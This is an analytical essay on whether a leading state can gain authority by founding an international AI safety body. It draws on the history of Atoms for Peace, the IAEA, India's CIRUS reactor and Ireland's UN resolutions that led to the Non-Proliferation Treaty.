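# International AI safety standards as a tool of national authority: the IAEA and nuclear non-proliferation as a model

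## What does it mean to use safety standards as a tool of national authority?

International AI safety standards are rules or recommendations, shared between states, on how to build or run AI systems so that they do not cause harm. No international organisation yet has the power both to write such standards and to check that companies and states follow them. People who want such an organisation often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Since 1957 it has published safety standards for civil nuclear energy and inspected nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons.

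Some of these proposals concern national power as well as safety. They hold that a state ahead in AI can found the international body, write its rules and gain influence through them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in May 2026 that the United States could use its lead to create such a body, with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, as reported in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

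Both men want the United States to stay ahead. Lehane's stated aim was safer and more resilient systems. His company, OpenAI, makes the link to American leadership more directly in *Keeping America out in front on AI*, which calls for standards "that can become a model for democracies around the world". Kratsios thinks each country's legislature should make the rules.

### Nuclear and AI basics

Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction that drives a reactor or a bomb. The most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

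Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach the 4.5 per cent used in reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 845 of the other atoms. To go on to the 90 per cent used in bombs, it has to remove only about 150 more. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work towards bomb material, and it can do the rest with the same machines. Reactors also provide a second route to bomb material, because they turn some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate out. This is why inspectors spend their time in civil facilities.

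A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips. "Compute" means both those chips and the calculation done on them. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or "weights". A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run.

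*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works on the comparison and found that scholars looking for an AI counterpart to fissile material tend to choose chips. Model weights fit the analogy less well. *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the Romanian outlet Digi24, contrasts the materials for a bomb, which governments can track and count, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt.

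### Three senses of national authority

National authority is a government's power to get its rules followed. In arguments about an AI body, the term shifts between authority over companies at home, over other states, and inside an international organisation. A government can gain one of these while losing another.

At home the means are law and licensing. No American company may run a power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency. In AI the sharpest example dates from June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a reported way round the models' protections. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric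 Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) contrasts the American president, who alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, with the heads of a few companies, who decide whether to release AI models. The June episode complicates this contrast, because the government showed that it could undo such a release within days. For safety standards themselves, the government has relied on promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026).

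A state exercises authority over other states mostly by controlling what it supplies to them. American firms may export reactors and reactor fuel only to states that have signed an agreement with Washington. Under the agreement, the buyer accepts inspections and promises not to enrich or reprocess the supplied material without American consent. The nearest AI example is the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", a rule that restricted AI exports and put partners such as India in a second tier. *We reject global AI governance*, in The Telegraph India, attributes this description to Kratsios, whose administration repealed the rule.

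Washington has since preferred agreements with partner countries. In November 2026 nine of them, including India, joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration is weak evidence of authority, because it shows only that ten governments could agree on a text. Stronger evidence would be a signatory changing its conduct at Washington's request. The June suspension is better evidence of other countries' dependence on Washington. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department later let Anthropic release its most capable model to roughly a hundred institutions, all of them American, and that European officials complained publicly about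 relying on decisions made in Washington.

Inside an international body, authority means seats, votes and control of the agenda. The IAEA's Statute reserves places on its 35-member Board of Governors for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the United States has always held one. AI has no comparable board, and the best available example, from the UN, shows weak national authority. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global control scheme. Two months later, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His request is not binding, but the American refusal did not take the subject off the UN's agenda.

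### Four instruments that the debate confuses

Setting safety standards and preventing the spread of weapons are separate jobs, and governments use different instruments for them. Lehane combined the two when describing the IAEA, according to Claims Journal, as an agency that sets safety standards to prevent the spread of weapons.

A safety standard is a rule or recommendation on how to build or run a technology so that it does not cause harm. A reactor standard might cover how to keep the fuel cool when the power fails, and an AI standard might cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. A state could follow every reactor safety standard and still build a bomb, but standards do provide a common technical language. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI writes that it expects one such effort, Appia, to help national and international institutions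 trust each other's work. Standards acquire force when somebody with power, such as a regulator or a large customer, insists on them.

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspections, which check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Inspectors compare a state's records with what they find in its plants. If the two do not match, the agency can report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone itself. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) illustrates this limit with the case of Iran. AI has no equivalent to these safeguards. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models, but under voluntary agreements with the developers.

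Export controls are limits a supplier state sets on selling a technology abroad. The state can impose them quickly because it needs nobody else's consent. The June order to Anthropic was an export control. These controls become less effective once buyers can find another supplier.

Finally, a treaty can forbid something outright. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, except the five the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. No treaty forbids states from training frontier models. Ian Hogarth, chair of the British institute, has suggested confining research on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to one secure international laboratory. Wasil notes that this would require a ban on such research everywhere else and a way to detect breaches.

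The nuclear non-proliferation regime consists of the treaty, in which states make their commitments, safeguards, which check that they keep them, and export controls, which reward those that do. Safety standards sit largely outside this regime, so if the United States gained influence from it, that alone does not show that a state can gain influence from safety standards. An AI body would need something besides the standards themselves to get states to comply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to accept this. The US-led forum he proposed in July 2026 would set standards and also make "the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This is conditional access, which means supplying a technology only to those who accept rules and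 checks. The forum's influence would come from control over the technology, which participants could get only by complying with the standards.

### The claim as four premises

A leading state is one whose companies or laboratories are ahead in AI. An oversight body is an international organisation that sets AI safety standards, checks compliance or does both. A leading state can gain authority by founding an oversight body only if four conditions hold. Each condition may hold for some rules and states but not others.

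1. The leading state can shape the rules. Its experts know the technology best, and it has something that others want. But it may need rules of its own first, and OpenAI argues that the United States cannot lead on international standards without a strong national foundation. There is also more than one place to win. Biometric Update describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN provides a forum, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators verify the results. A state might dominate the technical committees and still lose the argument over who enforces.

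2. Other states will accept the rules. This turns on their outside option, meaning what they can obtain if they refuse. A government that can buy a good model from another country, or download an open-weight one, has less reason to submit to inspection in return for access. Suspicion counts too. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, in what became known as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews. They conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

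3. Someone can check compliance. Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, whereas developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into, as SiliconANGLE observes. The tools are at an early stage: the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants government and industry to form a consortium to prototype verification technology. Nuclear inspection has its own limits, since it works only where a state opens the door. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant his inspectors had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, as quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar*.

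4. The leading state gains more than it gives up by binding itself. Rules that apply to everyone apply to its own companies, and it has the most advanced work to slow down. OpenAI says that it will advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its own progress suffers. A government that sees AI as a race will count that as a heavy cost. It could keep the cost down by reserving the right to leave, much as the United States in 2018 left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The easier it is for the leading state to walk away, however, the less its signature is worth to the states whose acceptance it needs.

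## What did the United States want from Atoms for Peace, and what did it get?

The American programme Atoms for Peace supplied other countries with research reactors, reactor fuel and nuclear training from the mid-1950s. It replaced a policy of secrecy that had kept most civil nuclear technology even from America's allies since 1946.

### The Baruch Plan and the years of secrecy

In March 1946 a committee advising the State Department produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Miller (2017) quotes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. The committee found that atomic weapons and civil atomic energy need the same industry and technology. It concluded that inspecting national plants would not be enough, and that an international authority should own or manage the dangerous ones. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, sent by President Truman, presented a version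 of this plan to the UN, adding punishments for violators that no great power could veto.

The two sides disagreed about the order of events. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. Soviet leaders wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up their veto. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still held a monopoly. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

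Congress had already chosen secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which made fissile material government property and barred Americans from sharing information on industrial uses, even with Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. The historian John Krige (2006) describes in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* how the restrictions also covered medicine and basic research. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, successfully opposed sending a small amount of radioactive phosphorus to the University of Helsinki. He feared it might end up in Soviet hands.

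European scientists resented this, and in September 1947 Truman opened a limited programme for exporting isotopes. Foreign laboratories that received them had to report on their work every six months and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit. This was an early form of conditional access, and it let American scientists see what foreign laboratories were doing. The arrangement depended on there being no other supplier, but by 1951 Britain and Canada were offering isotopes on much looser terms.

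The United States had also lost its weapons monopoly by then. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in August 1953 it tested a thermonuclear device about 25 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (Sokolski, 2024) treats the 1953 test as the spur for Eisenhower's programme.

### Eisenhower's fuel pool

Eisenhower presented the idea to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He admitted that the American atomic monopoly had ended "several years ago" and that the knowledge would eventually spread, possibly to every country. *Atoms for Peace* (1953), the Eisenhower Library's text of the speech, proposes that the governments "principally involved", chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would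 store the material and guard it against seizure. Its experts would work out how to allocate it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in countries short of power.

Eisenhower gave the pool four aims: to supply researchers around the world, to begin shrinking the destructive power of the stockpiles, to show that the great powers cared about more than armaments, and to open a new channel for talks. The stockpiles would shrink because material given to the pool could not be used in bombs. Contributions would start small, which Eisenhower saw as a great virtue because the powers could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection, the issue on which Baruch's plan had failed.

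In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower offered a supply of nuclear fuel. He said nothing about inspecting the countries that would receive it, and he proposed no safety standards for reactors. People who cite Atoms for Peace as a precedent for AI standards are therefore citing what officials added later.

### Motives on the record and motives inferred

Documents from the time leave little doubt that Eisenhower's advisers wanted a propaganda victory. C. D. Jackson, whom the president recruited from the publisher Time Incorporated, called the plan a "direct challenge to the Soviets' near monopoly of 'peace' propaganda". Aides suggested an American contribution that the United States could easily spare and the Soviet Union would struggle to match. Moscow would then have to choose between depleting its bomb material and looking like the obstacle to peace. A National Security Council paper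 that Eisenhower approved in March 1955 predicted that the Soviet Union would use atomic energy to win over "uncommitted areas of the world". Washington wanted to reach the roughly twenty countries that had become independent since 1945 before Moscow did.

Krige also argues that the speech was meant to distract from an enormous build-up of weapons. The build-up is well documented. Six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower's government had adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons like any other munitions, and the American stockpile grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. There is less evidence that the speech was meant to distract from it. Krige relies partly on a meeting at which Eisenhower worried that the world would think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" after the Bravo hydrogen bomb test. He dates the test to March 1953, but it took place in March 1954,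 three months after the speech, so the remark may help to explain why Eisenhower pressed on with the programme but cannot explain why he proposed it.

The United States also wanted intelligence. In 1950 a classified appendix to a State Department report recommended that American scientists use international congresses to learn what foreign colleagues were doing. Five years later the UN held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, with more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries. The Americans flew in a working reactor, which 50,000 people came to see. They also learned that Soviet physicists were much better than they had assumed. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who promoted the conference, had sat on the panel that wrote the 1950 report. Krige infers from this that Rabi knew the meeting could also be used to gather intelligence. The inference is reasonable, but it does not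 prove that the organisers planned the conference as an intelligence operation.

The broadest claim comes from Martin Medhurst, a scholar of political rhetoric whom Krige cites. Medhurst writes of "nuclear hegemony" and describes the reactor programme as a kind of industrial imperialism, in which the United States gained a technological and economic foothold by supplying advanced technology to countries not yet ready to exploit it. He also stresses that reactors were useful in bargaining with allies over uranium and over nuclear arms for NATO. The list of early recipients is consistent with this, since Turkey, Greece and Portugal were NATO members, while Belgium, Brazil and South Africa had access to uranium. But any American government of the 1950s would probably have started with its allies and trading partners, so the list alone does not establish the motive.

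Companies played a limited part in starting the programme. General Electric and Westinghouse did not want to build civil reactors without financial guarantees. The Atomic Energy Commission was trying to push them into the business, citing the race with the Soviet Union. Three weeks before the speech, the Commission had sent the Bureau of the Budget draft bills that would relax secrecy and let private firms develop the technology.

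In *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, Chernus treats the speech as an act of policy in itself, as well as a defence of one. The fate of the nuclear fuel pool that Eisenhower proposed fits that reading. The Soviet Union objected that the pool would disarm nobody. The IAEA opened in 1957, after long negotiations over its Statute, but it never became the large bank of fuel he had described.

### Bilateral agreements in place of the pool

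Atoms for Peace operated mainly through the US government. A new Atomic Energy Act, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August 1954, allowed private companies to own reactors and the government to share civil technology with foreign states. Each state first had to sign an agreement for cooperation, promising not to use what it received for weapons or pass it to others. By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 secret technical reports and released about a third of them in full.

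The first agreement on research reactors, with Turkey, followed in June 1955. By August the commission had negotiated two dozen, and by 1961 there were 39. A typical agreement gave the partner unclassified information on how to design, build and run a research reactor, and up to 6 kilograms of uranium at a time, enriched to 20 per cent. That quantity contains 1.2 kilograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb. Washington kept the right to check how the partner used the uranium.

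Under the bilateral agreements, the United States, rather than an international agency, decided who received what, on which terms, and whether deliveries continued. The agency would have allocated fuel from the pool under rules that the Soviet Union had helped to write. Chips for Peace, a later proposal for AI, takes its name from Atoms for Peace and offers access to chips on similar terms.

The choice of reactor strengthened the American position. Britain, France and Canada sold designs that ran on natural uranium, which many countries could mine or buy. American reactors needed enriched uranium, which few countries could make. Krige cautiously suggests that Washington promoted this design to combine sharing with surveillance. The Swedish case lends this some support, since Miller reports that the United States kept enriched uranium cheap to steer countries towards reactors less suited to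 making bombs.

Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, planning to generate electricity and obtain plutonium as a by-product. By the early 1960s, however, its reactors relied on heavy water from the United States, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of the agreement with Washington. Sweden also lacked a plant to separate the plutonium, and could not justify one on economic grounds before 1975. In 1963 officials in the energy programme decided that reactors running on American enriched uranium would cost less, even though those reactors came with inspections and yielded plutonium less suited to weapons. Sweden never built a bomb, and Miller counts its dependence on American supplies as one significant reason among several.

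The same pressure is easier to see in Taiwan. Most of the officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands over its nuclear programme, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled their fuel. But Taiwan also depended on the United States for its defence, so it is hard to tell how well the threat to cut off fuel would have worked alone.

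According to a Swiss report from January 1955, American officials had placed Iran and Turkey in a second tier of countries that would get economic aid and reactors. Iran signed its agreement with the United States in 1957. The United States supplied a research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967, and the highly enriched fuel for it. In the 1970s the United States still had enough influence over the Shah's government to obstruct the export of technology for separating plutonium. After the 1979 revolution it stopped supplying fuel. The reactor and the trained scientists remained in Iran, which turned to Argentina for replacement fuel. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent itself, saying it needed fuel for the Tehran reactor.

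A reactor could become a problem even sooner. Atoms for Peace sponsored Africa's first reactor, which opened in the Belgian Congo in 1959. The country became independent a year later, and civil war followed. According to TIME, the Atomic Energy Commission then instructed a CIA agent to steal the fuel rods, but the plan came to nothing.

### CIRUS and India's test

The programme's most damaging failure came in India. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a large research reactor, known as CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water it needed to run the reactor. India promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither secured the right to send inspectors.

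CIRUS started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which India could make into fuel itself, and was well suited to producing plutonium. By the mid-1960s Indian engineers had also built a plant at Trombay, near Mumbai, to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, with the help of techniques the United States had declassified under Atoms for Peace. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. Both suppliers had told India before the test that they rejected this interpretation. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but by then India did not need Canadian fuel.

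India had made a promise similar to Sweden's but was much less dependent on its suppliers. Sweden would have lost its fuel and its power programme if it had broken its promise, whereas India had already received almost everything it needed for a bomb, and its suppliers could not take it back.

### Does civil assistance spread weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compared countries and found that those receiving civil nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear aid. They found that states receiving the agency's help with the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mine to spent fuel,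 were also more likely to seek weapons.

These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, which analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, found strong evidence that suppliers use such aid to strengthen friendly states and their ties with them, and very little evidence that concern about proliferation guides their choices. On this evidence, the United States behaved much like other suppliers.

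Miller reached a different result by asking a narrower question. He compared countries with a nuclear power reactor operating or under construction to countries with none.

| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Share of states seeking the bomb that obtained it, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
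| Share of US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Chance that a state seeking the bomb faced US sanctions in a given year, 1945–2000 | 29% | 8.9% |

The percentages in the top row, which seem to support Fuhrmann, are based on about four new weapons programmes among countries with reactors and eleven among the rest. One of the four is Iran, whose power programme was dormant when it began work on weapons. Once Miller allows for wealth and industrial capacity, an energy programme raises the odds of seeking a bomb by about 40 per cent, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, his analysis could easily miss a moderate effect. A large effect is harder to reconcile with his results, since seven of his nine statistical models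 show a slight effect in the opposite direction.

He attributes the weak link to politics. A power programme gives a country more of the means to build a bomb, but it also draws the attention of foreign intelligence services and exposes the country to sanctions on its fuel. American analysts were less likely to underestimate a weapons programme when the country had power reactors, but they overestimated it in almost half of their assessments, so they were not clearly more accurate overall.

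Hymans (2011) argues in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that foreign cooperation can also hamper a developing country's weapons project by giving its scientists more power. He uses Tito's Yugoslavia as his case and draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's theory that people respond to a failing organisation by leaving, protesting or staying loyal.

Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller arises because they counted different things. Miller leaves out research reactors because he wants to know whether nuclear electricity leads to weapons. The early Atoms for Peace agreements mainly covered research reactors, and CIRUS was one. His reassuring result therefore provides little evidence about the programme's first decade. The restraints he describes also came late. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions when France built its bomb, and developed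 a stronger policy only after China's test in 1964. Congress made sanctions mandatory in the second half of the 1970s, and in 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied.

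## What happened at the United Nations in 1958, and how did it lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Countries' promises under Atoms for Peace covered only what the United States supplied. In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed at the United Nations that every state without nuclear weapons should promise not to make or acquire any. That wider promise became the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later.

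Contrary to a common account, the UN General Assembly did not adopt Aiken's resolution in 1958, or any other resolution on the subject. The First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the Assembly votes, approved one paragraph of his draft, which recognised the danger of more states getting nuclear weapons. Aiken then withdrew the rest. The United Nations' *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), a procedural history of the treaty, wrongly states that the committee adopted the draft, though it correctly records that the Assembly passed nothing.

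### Aiken's bargain

Frank Aiken first set out the idea of limiting the number of nuclear states on 19 September 1958, in *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly* (Aiken, 1958). He saw no hope of complete nuclear disarmament in the near future, partly because nobody could verify that a state had destroyed all its bombs. In the meantime, he wanted to keep the "nuclear club" at four members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, although France had not yet tested a weapon.

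The four would first agree not to supply nuclear weapons to any other country. The Assembly would then call on all other states not to make or acquire them. Finally, those states would sign a convention that bound them not to do so and put their civil nuclear work under UN supervision.

A month later Aiken took a smaller version to the First Committee. *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958), issued by Ireland's Department of External Affairs, also includes the texts he submitted. Aiken argued that the danger would grow much faster than the number of nuclear states. He said the existing nuclear powers had great cities to lose and faced opponents who could retaliate, but the weapons would become cheaper and reach states with less to lose, and eventually revolutionary groups. He argued that one old bomb used in a local quarrel could start a world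 war.

His draft resolution asked only for a committee to study the problem and report the following year. The bargain appeared in amendments to an American-backed resolution on nuclear tests, as a temporary measure that would last only through the test-ban talks and any pause in testing that followed.

### The vote of 31 October 1958

On the evening of the vote, Aiken asked the committee to adjourn so delegations could study his draft. He lost by 36 votes to 26, with 16 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 970th Meeting* (1958). He then asked for a vote on the draft's second paragraph alone. It recognised that the number of nuclear states might increase, which would aggravate international tensions and make disarmament harder. The committee approved it by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions.

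Aiken explained the withdrawal to the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, on 20 May 1959. The Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* records four reasons:

1. The vote had achieved his main purpose, which was to have the danger recognised.
2. After that, it would have been wrong to divide the committee over the mere machinery for studying the problem.
3. A new Disarmament Commission could deal with the proposals.
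4. Many governments had not had time to study the draft. They might have voted against it, which would have damaged the chances of a final agreement.

The last reason best fits that evening's events, because Aiken had just failed to get the extra time and more than half the states had abstained in the vote on his paragraph.

### NATO's plans for sharing nuclear weapons

The Soviet bloc voted for the paragraph and Western-aligned states abstained, as the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. He identifies NATO's nuclear-sharing plans as Aiken's main obstacle. The Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States wanted to restore its allies' confidence that it would defend them with nuclear weapons. That December, NATO's heads of government decided to stockpile American warheads in Europe. Other members' forces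 would use the warheads in a war, but the United States would keep custody of them until then.

A week before the vote, the State Department (1958) sent its UN delegation arguments against the Irish proposals. The delegates could say that the United States shared Aiken's aim and that American law already forbade giving other countries custody of nuclear weapons. However, the United States could not accept an obligation that nobody could verify, or one that stood apart from wider disarmament. The department added a reason that "cannot of course be used publicly": Washington was arranging the NATO stockpile, and opponents could accuse it of spreading nuclear weapons itself.

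Aiken told the committee that the objection about verification had more substance than the others, because there was probably no sure way to detect a secret delivery of bombs. But he argued that a supplier would have little to gain, since it would give away some of its own power and face disgrace if caught. According to a State Department telegram, when Irish diplomats repeated this argument in 1959, American officials answered that the Soviet Union had a long record of defying Assembly resolutions.

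Even so, verification does not seem to have decided the American position. In November 1960 the State Department (1960) told its embassy in Paris that the lack of control was "not major point". The department was more worried that a moral commitment with no time limit would restrict what NATO could do later.

The Soviet Union had less to lose by voting yes. The former Irish diplomat Dorr (2010) points out in *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* that it had little interest in giving its weapons to others. It also strongly opposed any arrangement that might give West Germany access to nuclear weapons, and Aiken's proposal was awkward for NATO's nuclear-sharing plans.

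### The Irish resolutions of 1959 to 1961

Aiken returned to the subject every year until 1961, asking for more each time.

| Date | Text | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1958 | One paragraph, First Committee only | 37–0–44 | None; it recognised the danger |
| 20 November 1959 | Resolution 1380 | 68–0–12 | A disarmament committee should consider ways to avert the danger, including an agreement with inspection |
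| 20 December 1960 | Resolution 1576 | 68–0–26 | Governments should seek a permanent agreement and meanwhile hold back voluntarily |
| 4 December 1961 | Resolution 1665 | Acclamation, without a vote | States should conclude an international agreement |

In 1959 the two blocs switched positions. The United States and its NATO allies, apart from France, voted for the resolution, while the Soviet bloc abstained. Dorr finds this odd, but the drafting helps explain it. Irish diplomats had worked with the American mission on a text that Washington could tolerate. It called only for a study, mentioned inspection, and described an agreement under which nuclear powers would not hand over control of their weapons. Since the United States kept custody of its warheads in Europe, it could argue that the NATO stockpile complied. The ten-nation committee that received the request met in Geneva from March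 to June 1960 but did not discuss it.

The 1960 text caused more trouble because it called for immediate restraint. The State Department decided to abstain and urged NATO allies to do the same. Britain planned to vote yes, apparently reasoning that NATO could share weapons without "relinquishing control" of them. The department conceded that the wording allowed this reading but called the distinction artificial.

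Aiken saw an opportunity when John F. Kennedy became US president in January 1961. In March, Ireland's Department of External Affairs, which Aiken headed, sent Irish embassies its paper *Arms Control* (1961), which quoted Kennedy's view that Moscow also recognised the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger. *Arms Control* proposed that the nuclear powers, possibly led by the United States, declare that they would comply with the 1960 resolution.

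On 11 October the United States told NATO's council that it would vote for the new Irish resolution if Ireland accepted some amendments, according to a telegram to the State Department (1961). Two weeks later the Americans proposed accepting the text as it stood, according to another telegram to the State Department (1961). Belgium and NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, led the opposition, and Belgium called acceptance a dangerous path for the West.

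Kennedy's government changed its mind about the resolution without giving up nuclear sharing. The final text still referred to "relinquishing control". A year earlier, Washington had called the distinction based on that wording artificial. During the debate, the American delegate defended NATO's stockpiles.

Ireland had written the resolution so that both superpowers could support it, as Ronan (1961), a member of the Irish delegation, describes in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. The Irish showed drafts to both sides in advance. In deference to the Soviet Union, they moved inspection and control from the paragraph that called for an agreement to the preamble. They also left out any ban on stationing nuclear weapons in an ally's territory, which NATO would have resisted.

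A Swedish resolution from the same session shows how much that omission mattered. It asked the UN secretary-general to find out under what conditions states without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them or host another country's. The resolution passed in committee by 57 votes to 12, with 32 abstentions, and the United States and Britain were among the 12.

France would not vote for the Irish text either. To avoid an abstention, the Irish suggested adopting it by acclamation, and the French reluctantly agreed not to object. Dorr, who attended the Assembly session as the most junior member of the Irish delegation, writes that the resolution passed unanimously, with no room for reservations. Ronan's report, written the next day, shows that France did have reservations, which the procedure kept off the record.

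### MacEntee's objection

Aiken also faced opposition within his own government. Seán MacEntee, the health minister and deputy prime minister, argued against the policy in a January 1961 statement, *Nuclear Weapons* (MacEntee, 1961). He objected that UN members were supposed to be equal in status and rights, whereas Aiken's proposal would let states that had been rich and powerful enough to build the bomb keep it and forbid weaker ones from ever having it. To MacEntee this amounted to saying that "might is right". He also rejected the idea that new nuclear states would be less responsible than the existing ones. He thought Ireland, Sweden or the Netherlands would be much less likely to use the bomb than Russia or the United States.

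Aiken had answered the complaint about equality at the UN in October 1958. He argued that a state that chose not to make nuclear weapons lost no sovereignty, just as it lost none by signing other conventions. He also said that countries that could build the bomb but chose not to would gain prestige. He asked delegates who called the plan undemocratic whether they would prefer an "atomic democracy" in which every state had nuclear weapons.

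This answers the concern about sovereignty better than the concern about inequality, because states can freely sign a treaty that still gives some of them a lasting advantage. Aiken had admitted this in September 1958, when he referred to the "privileged status" of the nuclear powers and asked the other states to accept their own position as permanent.

MacEntee's practical predictions were partly right. He believed that governments supported the Irish resolutions because they expected nothing to come of them, but seven years later a treaty was ready to sign. He also doubted that the UN could stop India or Pakistan from getting the bomb if China got one. Both countries built the bomb after China did, and neither has joined the treaty.

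### From the resolution to a treaty

Resolution 1665 did not assign the negotiations to any particular body. In March 1962 a new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee began meeting in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairs. Its members included eight non-aligned states, among them India, Sweden and Mexico. The United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* notes that France had a seat but did not take part.

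At first, each superpower put its non-proliferation clauses inside a draft treaty on general and complete disarmament. India's delegate had warned in 1961 that this would make the Irish resolution almost useless, since other countries could build bombs during the long wait for disarmament. The United States submitted the first draft treaty that dealt only with non-proliferation in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own in September.

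Nuclear sharing within NATO remained a difficulty. American officials had planned a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that NATO members would operate together. Moscow opposed anything that might give West Germany control over nuclear weapons. Aiken maintained that the 1961 resolution could accommodate NATO sharing. NATO never built the fleet. The treaty banned the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them but did not mention weapons stationed abroad, so American warheads could stay in Europe under American guard.

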